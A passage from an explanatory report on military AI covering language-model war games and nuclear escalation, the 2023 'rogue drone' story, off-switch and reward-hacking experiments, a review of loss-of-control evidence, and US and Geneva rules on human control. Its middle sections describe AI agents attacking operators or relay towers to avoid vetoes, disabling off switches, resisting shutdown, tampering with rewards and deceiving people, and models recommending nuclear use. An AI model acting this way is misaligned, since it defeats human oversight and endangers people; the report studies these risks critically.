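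League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found more direct evidence that rules matter. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In their game, AI players handled a border crisis between two nuclear powers and could write any move they liked and set their own aims. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

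| Study | What the models were trying to do | How they moved | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Pursue national aims, some of them in conflict | Up to three actions a day from a list of 27 | 0 to 0.2% of actions, for models with safety training |
| Payne | Win territory, sometimes by a deadline | One of 30 options each turn | In 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state on one decision | One of five options, once | Under 2% of answers |
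| League and Dawson | Set their own aims, or win the dispute | Free text | Only when told to win |

League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version, and their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves. They say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only one of the two at a time. This would be cheap compared with almost anything else in defence research.

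Training may also matter. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that models learn strategy from public writing, which has much more about threats and deterrence than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons to deter adversaries, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but cannot be complete, since League and Dawson's players had presumably learned from much the same writing and still found ways out.

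Newer models almost never choose nuclear use when asked for one decision, but they often do in a long contest that rewards escalation, so there is no single answer yet to whether they escalate less than older models. Researchers would have to run old and new models through the same game to measure a change between generations.

### From the game to the headquarters

A model's choice in a game is weak evidence of what an armed force would do. No nuclear power is known to let a language model order an attack, and a model's recommendation would pass through officers, lawyers and political leaders who can reject it. Panda and Reddie argue that war games exist to study human judgement, so researchers can learn only about the models from games between them. Games with human players are imperfect too. League and Dawson note that these games bias players towards action, and there has been no nuclear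 war against which researchers could check the choices of human or model players.

The results matter more for advice. Military planners usually prepare several courses of action for a commander to compare, and a language model can draft a list of them in seconds. If the model readily includes a nuclear threat, it could make that seem like a normal option, even if the commander rejects it this time. The officer who reads the list may also be prone to automation bias. An analyst has already turned a chatbot's answer into the false report about the Chinese ship.

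The most worrying result here is the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For about a quarter of the questions, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Five officers who each put the same question to the same model could arrive at a meeting with contradictory advice, which might at least make them suspicious. An officer who asked only once would have no sign that the model could just as easily have recommended something else.

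Consistency doesn't guarantee good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent. A staff that wanted to rely on such software would have to test the exact system it used, with its own documents and instructions, because these could change the answers in either direction.

### Can automation calm a crisis?

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a lot of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says nobody had properly tested the warnings about flash wars, and reports its own test.

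In early 2023, CSIS ran a war game in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security led a fictional country whose ally was under threat from a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly split them into two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's military AI was. The rival's moves followed the same script for both groups. In the opening crisis, the groups chose similar mixes of diplomatic, economic and military measures, with no statistically significant difference.

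This is some evidence that experienced people do not panic at the mention of AI. But with about 15 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a large effect. With groups this small, a difference between 40 and 70 per cent support for a military response would reach statistical significance less than half the time. The game also had no automated forces, so it could not test RAND's concern that their speed causes escalation.

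The CSIS study's best argument is that governments often escalate because they don't know what the other side is doing, so software that makes sense of more data could reassure them. American spy satellites gave similar reassurance in 1961, when they showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, not the hundreds that many in Washington had feared. But information that reassures one government can alarm the other. Washington then made its superiority public, and some historians count this among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

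CSIS adds that wars are rare, so software that learns from past data can be expected to treat extra reconnaissance flights as routine and not as the start of an attack. But its designers may set it to raise many false alarms, because missing a real attack would be disastrous. The false alarm from the satellite system Petrov was monitoring shows that automated warning can create a crisis by itself.

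Automation could also let leaders wait before they retaliate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", to ensure a nuclear launch even if an attack had killed the leadership. People who worked on it later said that it eased the pressure on leaders to respond to an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow anyway. Schelling's problem shows why this might work. If a country is sure to hit back, its score for being attacked first might rise from 0 to 2. With fast weapons, waiting would then be better as long as the chance of an attack was below 50 per cent, up from 25 per cent. However, there is no public record of Perimeter making a Soviet leader wait in a crisis, and such a system could also turn a false reading into a launch. CSIS warns that an attack on an enemy's command network might trigger one of these systems.

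There is better evidence that losing an uncrewed aircraft creates less pressure for revenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, and said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of a drone. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that war-game players who had lost a drone responded more mildly than those who had lost a crewed aircraft.

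Because drones carry no crew, they are also more tempting to send and to shoot at. In 2019, an Iranian commander said his forces had shot down an American drone when they could have hit a nearby American aircraft with about 35 people on board. RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. If, for example, drones made such incidents four times as common and each incident a third as likely to bring retaliation, retaliation would rise by a third overall. Nobody has measured both effects together, and the balance could easily differ between a quiet border and a crisis in which both sides already expect an attack.

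## The "rogue drone" story of 2023 and AI that resists control

In Payne's war games, language models used nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded them for gaining territory. Badly chosen rewards could also make an AI system work against the people who supervise it. The best-known military example is a story about a simulation that never took place, in which a drone attacked its own operator.

### What Colonel Hamilton said

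At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes forbade an attack. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, according to the Society's account of his talk, which is quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. He said the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

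A screenshot of this passage spread on social media, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. On the evening of Thursday 1 June, the Air Force denied that it had run any such test. The next day, the Society said in a notice added to its website that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

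An Air Force spokesperson also said Hamilton's comments had been "taken out of context". This is hard to reconcile with his words "We were training it in simulation". The War Zone pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at his base in Florida. But Hamilton himself withdrew the claim, and nobody has produced evidence of a test.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsday scenarios to focus on real dangers, such as the false report about the Chinese ship. Hamilton's story is a fair example of such a scenario. The reasoning behind it is sound enough to examine, although the story is not evidence of what any machine has done.

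### Why removing the operator could pay

Suppose a drone in training gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It carries 20 missiles and finds 20 sites per mission, but its operator vetoes strikes on half of them. The drone scores 100 if it obeys, but if it fires one missile at the operator, it can destroy 19 sites and score 190. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training Hamilton described, makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so it would favour attacking the operator.

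The designers might respond by deducting 150 points for harming the operator.

| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Points deducted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every veto | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Attacks the operator | 19 | 150 | 40 |
| Attacks the radio tower | 19 | 0 | 190 |
| Stays out of radio range and misses five sites | 15 | 0 | 150 |

The penalty protects the operator, but the vetoes still deprive the drone of 100 points. It therefore scores higher by avoiding them in any way that loses it fewer points than that. The designers could add a penalty for attacking the tower, but they would have to anticipate every other way of avoiding vetoes.

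It would be better to give the drone points only for sites that the operator approved. It would then score 100 by obeying and nothing without an operator. But it could still gain points by getting more approvals, for example by exaggerating the threat from a site.

The designers could also compensate the drone for each veto, but the right amount is hard to find. Riedl and Harrison explain in *Enter the Matrix* (2017) that too small a reward does not change the best decision. At 4 points per veto, the obedient drone scores 140, still less than 190. At 12 points it scores 220, but a veto is now worth more than a destroyed site, so the drone gains by picking targets its operator will refuse. Riedl and Harrison suggest moving an interrupted agent into a simulated world where it keeps collecting reward and so loses nothing. That might work in training, but a weapon in battle would have false information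 about what it had destroyed.

Hamilton's story also depends on what the drone does when it receives no orders. If it may fire only after an explicit "go", it can't score points once it destroys the tower, because no approvals can reach it. Removing the operator helps the drone score points only if it may fire when it receives no orders. Armies have a reason to build drones that way, because enemy jamming also blocks orders.

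### A small test with an off switch

Leike, Martic and colleagues ran a much simpler version of the experiment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which software agents learned to cross a small grid. An agent lost a point for each step and gained 50 for reaching the goal. One square on the direct route had a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent until the run ended at 100 steps. The agent could leave that route to press a button that turned the freezing off.

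The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). An agent that reaches the goal therefore scores 42 by the direct route and 38 by the detour. A frozen agent ends up with about −100, so the direct route scores on average

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

and pressing the button is far better for an agent that maximises points.

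Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on this task, and only one learned to press the button. That algorithm learned from the results of its own behaviour, including interruptions. The other estimated how good each move would be if it could always make the best moves afterwards, so the interruptions did not deter it from taking the direct route. Even this result depended on which move the program recorded when an interruption overrode the agent's choice. A reward that favours disabling the off switch therefore does not guarantee that a system will learn to do so.

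Neither algorithm needed to understand what the button was for, because trial and error was enough. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the related point that a kill switch is easy to install, but it is hard to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of these tests. One model scored almost perfectly on the off-switch test, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the freezing square for an object to collect. An army that looked only at the score would have concluded that the model accepted interruption.

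Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on other tests from the set. The training raised the points shown to the models but not a hidden score for safe behaviour, which sometimes fell. The instructions did not mention the goal or the safety rules, which may explain some of the unsafe behaviour. When the researchers told one model the goal of a boat race, it did much better, but still much worse than the best model, which had not been told it.

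### What a real weapon would need

Hamilton's scenario could happen with a real weapon only if several conditions were all met. The system must discover that the operator is an obstacle, either by planning or by trying many actions in a simulator where the operator and the tower can be destroyed. Its training must reward destroying targets even without approval, and the behaviour must carry over from the simulator to the field. It must also be able to fire at its own side without approval, which would be an odd design for a weapon that needs approval to fire at the enemy. The War Zone asked why designers would rely on deducting points when they could block such attacks outright with geofencing, which keeps a weapon out of set areas, or add a separate kill switch.

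Target-recognition software meets almost none of these conditions. Engineers train it to label pictures correctly, so its training does not reward destroying a target, and it has no plan that an operator could obstruct. The software that Ukrainian specialists described in the Molniya is unable to infer that someone might stop it, though it can still help kill the wrong people.

An AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, makes a plan, uses other software as tools and revises the plan when something changes. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that such agents can fail in ways that older military automation cannot. A drone that flies between fixed points can't misinterpret an instruction, and a preprogrammed targeting system can't accept a correction and then plan around it.

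In a hypothetical example from Sahoo, a commander tells eight surveillance drones to ignore a target because the data about it may be false. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo would divide the actual change in behaviour by the change the commander intended, which gives 0.4. He would require at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones. Operators would regularly send harmless test orders that look like routine commands to catch the problem early.

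These measurements would give commanders evidence of whether an agent obeys, which its acknowledgements could not provide. But the lower pass mark seems too generous, since a drone could pass by making only 60 per cent of the change its commander wanted. Sahoo would also enforce restrictions from outside the agent, so that it could not plan around them. This outside enforcement matters more than the exact pass mark, because an agent might follow every test order and still resist a correction that conflicted with its main goal.

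### The evidence by October 2026

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, reviews the evidence for active loss of control. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 ratings in all.

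| Property | Ratings for | Ratings against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people to reach a goal | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Understanding its own situation, such as being in a test | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Planning and acting independently | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in its reward | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
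| Persuading people | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Pursuing an unintended goal learned in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |

Their overall verdict on loss of control was also "weakly plausible", which means that some evidence points towards the danger but has serious flaws. The term describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

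The work on shutdown comes closest to Hamilton's story. One study tested 16 models in invented crises, and models acted to preserve themselves. But in these scenarios harmful action was the only way to protect the model's goal, and models sometimes justified it by their organisation's interests rather than their own survival. In the other study, the behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. The models may therefore have been playing a role the scenario suggested.

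The evidence on rewards is more worrying in one respect, because models that had learned to exploit flaws in simple tasks sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, after training designed to encourage such exploits, but further safety training did not eliminate it.

Stricter raters would have called six of the eight properties speculative, while more generous ones would have rated deception and independent action "highly plausible". Uuk and colleagues chose influential studies, which probably favours striking results. Several of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of AI, so their modest verdict is more credible than the same verdict from a company selling models. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, warns that AI companies have considerable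 power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. Several of the 19 studies came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they include evidence both for and against the properties, and the strongest evidence against a property came from Google DeepMind.

The review's main limitation is that it covers models only up to mid-2025, and newer ones can plan and act for much longer. Kempkey and colleagues list two incidents reported in July 2026 as loss of control, one at the UK's AI Security Institute and one during an evaluation at OpenAI. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems could not yet create loss-of-control scenarios and that there was too little evidence to determine when they might. An incident that people contain does not contradict this finding, because it does not meet the report's strict definition of loss of control.

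Better tests may not settle the matter either. Uuk and colleagues point out that it could be irresponsible to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. Strong evidence might therefore be missing even if the danger were real.

### Whether war makes such failures likelier

Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways in which wars where great powers don't fight each other directly could increase the danger. They call this the most speculative part of their work and give no numerical estimates for it.

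The first hypothesis is that armies in a hurry will deploy AI systems before the systems are reliable. Another is that a government short of staff will give AI systems more information, more authority and less supervision, so a system with the wrong goals could do more harm. Kempkey and colleagues also expect failures to be harder to detect and stop in a war zone. Outsiders may not see what happened or be able to tell whether AI caused it, and they may have no safe way to reach the system and switch it off.

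The record so far supports the first hypothesis only in part. Russia apparently tested experimental drones over Zaporizhzhia, as an army in a hurry might. But after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, American commanders restricted the batteries in the middle of a war because they were doing more harm than good. Kempkey and colleagues accept that armies may prefer reliable systems, and that making systems safe may reduce their performance only slightly. Neither the drone tests nor the Patriot shootdowns involved an AI system that resisted control, so they show only how armies treat unreliable weapons.

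The usual reply to all three hypotheses is that military systems are narrow, closely held and physically limited. A drone that ignored its operator would still run out of fuel and ammunition, and it could not repair or rearm itself. Armies can also keep software on isolated networks and give it few tools. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that separate, limited deployments might avoid some failures. Their hypotheses also apply only if the armed forces in these wars obtain highly capable AI.

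This reply is strong for weapons like the Molniya but weaker for software at headquarters. An agent that drafts plans and passes orders between systems doesn't run out of fuel, and it may affect many units at once. Language models are already used alongside the Maven targeting system, although people still approve the targets. An isolated network would make it harder for such an agent to reach outside computers, but wouldn't stop it from misleading the staff who depend on it. Secrecy could even make this harder to discover, because fewer outside researchers could examine the system.

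## What US policy and the Geneva talks require of human control

Governments could reduce several of these dangers with rules about how much control people must keep over weapons. The two most important sets of rules are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which has bound American forces since 2012, and the rules for all states that a UN expert group has been drafting in Geneva. The Geneva rules do not yet bind any state.

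### What the American directive requires

The directive's main requirement is that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgement doesn't require approving each shot. A commander who studies a drone's target profile, chooses the area and decides to launch it has exercised judgement, even if nobody can intervene afterwards.

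The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, though people often read more into it. Human Rights Watch objected that the 2023 revision kept the ambiguities of the 2012 wording. Some flexibility makes sense, since a ship's gun with seconds to fire can't have the same supervision as a drone that searches for an hour. But without a stated minimum, it is hard to show that a weapon fails the test.

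The other requirements are easier to check. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and retest it after software changes to confirm its safety features still work. A weapon that can't keep to the commander's limits must end the engagement or request operator input. Designers must protect it against tampering and cyber attack, in proportion to the harm an intruder could do. Operators must learn the weapon's limitations. If the Army had followed such a rule in 2003, Patriot crews would have known that their system could misidentify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

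The DoD defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level. Its directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

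Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles. The Patriot would probably qualify, so the military could field a new weapon of the same kind without the review, but would still have to test it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

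It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress now gets more information than the public. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons and expected duration, according to the policy archive AGORA.

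### A 90-day revision and a new command

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later to ask what would protect troops and allies if the update cut back testing or human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his argument that the United States could lose its bases in an allied country if a weapon made a deadly mistake there, and that an enemy might therefore deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into making one. This military reason for careful testing might persuade officers who are not persuaded by humanitarian arguments.

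The 90 days ran out on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, but in mid-November an AFP article in Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), still gave "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American standard. A yearly review could help the Pentagon learn from accidents, but it also gives each administration an opportunity to loosen the rules. A Senate bill would make that harder by putting some of the testing rules into law and requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill also calls for human judgement but doesn't define it.

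On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported that it would be the military's 12th combatant command and would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to the timetable Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

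The command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to keep adapting them. The quoted wording does not mention human judgement, but this proves little because the directive would bind the new commander like any other. Hegseth wants the command to have powers like those of an armed service, however, so it might buy the weapons it uses. Its leaders would then have a strong interest in quick approvals, which would make it more important that the senior reviewers are outside the command.

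### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Under the directive, the Pentagon decides whether a weapon is reliable enough. In early 2026 it disagreed with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over how the company's AI model, Claude, could be used. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that companies must let it put their AI models to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with measures that the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented for a prominent American technology firm. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. American forces still used Claude in the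 war with Iran.

The directive makes DoD personnel responsible for how they use AI. One argument for the Pentagon's position is therefore that a commander who may face trial for an unlawful attack should decide which lawful tools to use, and that an unelected company should not be able to veto that decision. A force that depends on a supplier's model could also lose the ability to fight if the supplier withdrew it during a war.

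Anthropic's main argument about weapons is technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Gulf News. He was describing the most advanced general-purpose models at the time, and his claim could stop being true as models improve, so it is weaker than saying that machines should never choose whom to kill. The models' inconsistent answers in the CSIS test of nuclear decisions are some evidence for Amodei's claim. It has little bearing on the small vision programs that guide drones like the Molniya, which do a much narrower job.

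Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should judge reliability. The supplier knows most about how its model fails. The Army had evidence of a dangerous fault in the Patriot and didn't tell its crews, which is a reason to want someone outside the armed forces to judge reliability. But Anthropic can't see most of what happens in a classified operation, and another company might drop its safeguards to win the contract. A limit set by Congress would avoid giving a company a veto, and commanders already answer to the law.

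The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It prevents a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the memorandum also restricts disabling, degrading or materially modifying a system. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed.

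The Next Web described the feud as ongoing in June, but by then the government had made the Pentagon's position a condition of doing business with the government. The restriction on modifying models has received too little attention. It protects soldiers from a tool that changes without warning, but it could also delay repairs if a company finds a dangerous fault and has to wait for permission to fix it.

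### The expert group's text

The Geneva group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 member states can block a text. In September 2026 it agreed on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

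The chair's draft of March 2026 described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This is close to the American definition, with two differences. The parts need not be in one machine, so a sensor, a computer and a missile in three places could together count as an autonomous weapon. The draft's definition also depends on what the system can do, whereas the American exemptions depend partly on how its users intend to operate it.

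Controls on such weapons build on a report the group adopted in 2023, in which states agreed that they should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The chair's later drafts also dealt with whether users can predict a weapon's effects and intervene after activating it. People set most of these limits before launch. The phrase "when necessary" weakens the agreement because each state decides for itself when a limit is necessary.

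The delegates also argued about the word "control". In March the American delegation opposed "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care". A good-faith standard would depend on what a person honestly believed rather than what they were able to do. Officers who approved the school in Minab as a target may have honestly believed that it was a naval building, so they could have met that standard while having very little control over whom they killed. Much would depend on how strictly lawyers interpreted "care".

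### Prohibited weapons and restricted weapons

Many states support a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but they disagree about which weapons to prohibit. The narrowest version would prohibit only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as one that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians in any setting. The law of war already forbids these, so the prohibition would clarify the law but add little protection.

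The ICRC's prohibited tier would include weapons that behave unpredictably or target people. The ICRC would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. This would rule out a drone that looks for propane tanks at a petrol station, however accurately it recognised them.

Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reports. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the group that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that existing law was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. France's policy falls between these positions. It rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons for its own forces but allows "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control", according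 to Gulf News.

China's position is less strict than it looks. In a 2022 paper for the group, it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that are lethal, work without any human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, attack indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, almost nothing qualifies. A maker could add an off switch that jamming makes useless and still argue that people can stop the weapon. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* contends that both the United States and China are abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare.

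### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members of the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what would follow the expert group's work. The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are members of the convention, they make up about three quarters of its membership. Jurist describes the 98 more loosely, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

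*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's wording weakened. Løvold supports a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Supporters then gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States.

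| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

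Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" because its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. It also opposed the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold blames both powers for weakening the text, but in his account of the last hours only Russia objects. The final mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

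The loss of the word "negotiate" probably matters less than it first seemed. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. Unlike the Geneva mandate, however, that mandate named a convention from the start, and the committee could vote if consensus failed. The more serious losses are therefore the commitment to a binding protocol and the mention of prohibitions, because opponents can now dispute at every meeting whether the instrument should contain prohibitions.

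Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both views are reasonable, because the group has a deadline and the task of writing a text, but any state can still keep substantive rules out of it.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, after consensus talks disappointed them. They got strong treaties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the forces that operated the Patriots in Iraq, the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia or Maven in the war with Iran. It could still restrain many other armies and make such weapons harder to sell. A consensus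 text might include the major powers but require little of them.

### How the rules apply to a drone

Suppose the US Army wanted to field a drone like the Molniya, with a camera, a list of object types and no radio. Under the directive it would be an autonomous weapon, because "propane tanks" is a class of targets and not a specific group that an operator has selected. It would need both senior reviews because it is an offensive weapon. The officials would have to verify that it stays within the intended time and area and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A timer that disarms the drone might satisfy part of these requirements.

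The lack of a radio would be a harder problem. The directive includes the DoD's AI principles, one of which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody could do that to a drone without a receiver. Strict reviewers might reject the drone or insist on a receiver that only accepts an abort order. Others might decide the timer is enough, since the principle does not specify who or what must deactivate the weapon.

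The Army might also be able to avoid the senior review by describing the same drone differently. The directive treats a "fire and forget" missile, which finds its target after launch, as semi-autonomous if its users' procedures make it likely that only the targets they selected are in view when its seeker switches on. If officers picked one particular tank and switched the camera on just before the drone arrived, they could argue that the drone is semi-autonomous too. It would still count as autonomous under the Geneva characterisation, which depends on what a weapon can do, and states would have to consider limits on its targets, area and flight time.

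Neither set of rules would have bound the Russian operators in Zaporizhzhia, and limits on targets would not have stopped the drone from hitting a wall on its way. The American requirement of realistic testing is more useful for preventing such a crash, provided the tests include flying between tall buildings with a live camera and outdated terrain images.

### Where target-proposing software falls

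Software that proposes targets mostly falls outside both sets of rules. The US directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". The missile that hit the school in Minab would count as semi-autonomous because it went where people had sent it, so it would need no senior review. In Geneva, the chair's characterisation excludes a system when a human operator intervenes in selecting the target, even if the operator spends only a second on it.

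Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the talks' agenda was "very narrow" because it leaves out AI that generates targets. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what kind of supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than act as a rubber stamp. Governments discuss military AI more broadly elsewhere. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes growing attention to it in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a series of summits on responsible military AI. The summits have produced political commitments but no binding law.

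CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would bring software like Maven under the Pentagon's testing rules. But such a network changes constantly, so a senior review of every substantial change could either paralyse it or itself become a formality. A narrower rule that tests the staff and the software together might work better. The Pentagon could let a headquarters use the software in war only after its staff had caught a minimum share of the schools and clinics planted in exercises like those suggested for Maven.

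| Risk | American directive | Geneva texts and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks the wrong object | Testing and, for most autonomous weapons, senior review | Limits on targets, area and duration |
| Nobody can recall a drone | It must break off outside its limits; a timer may be enough | Ability to intervene, in the chair's drafts |
| An enemy takes over a drone | Cybersecurity and protection against tampering | A 2019 principle tells states to consider it |
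| An officer approves an outdated target | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| An AI-written report contains a false claim | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Two sides' systems escalate a crisis | No specific rule | No specific rule |

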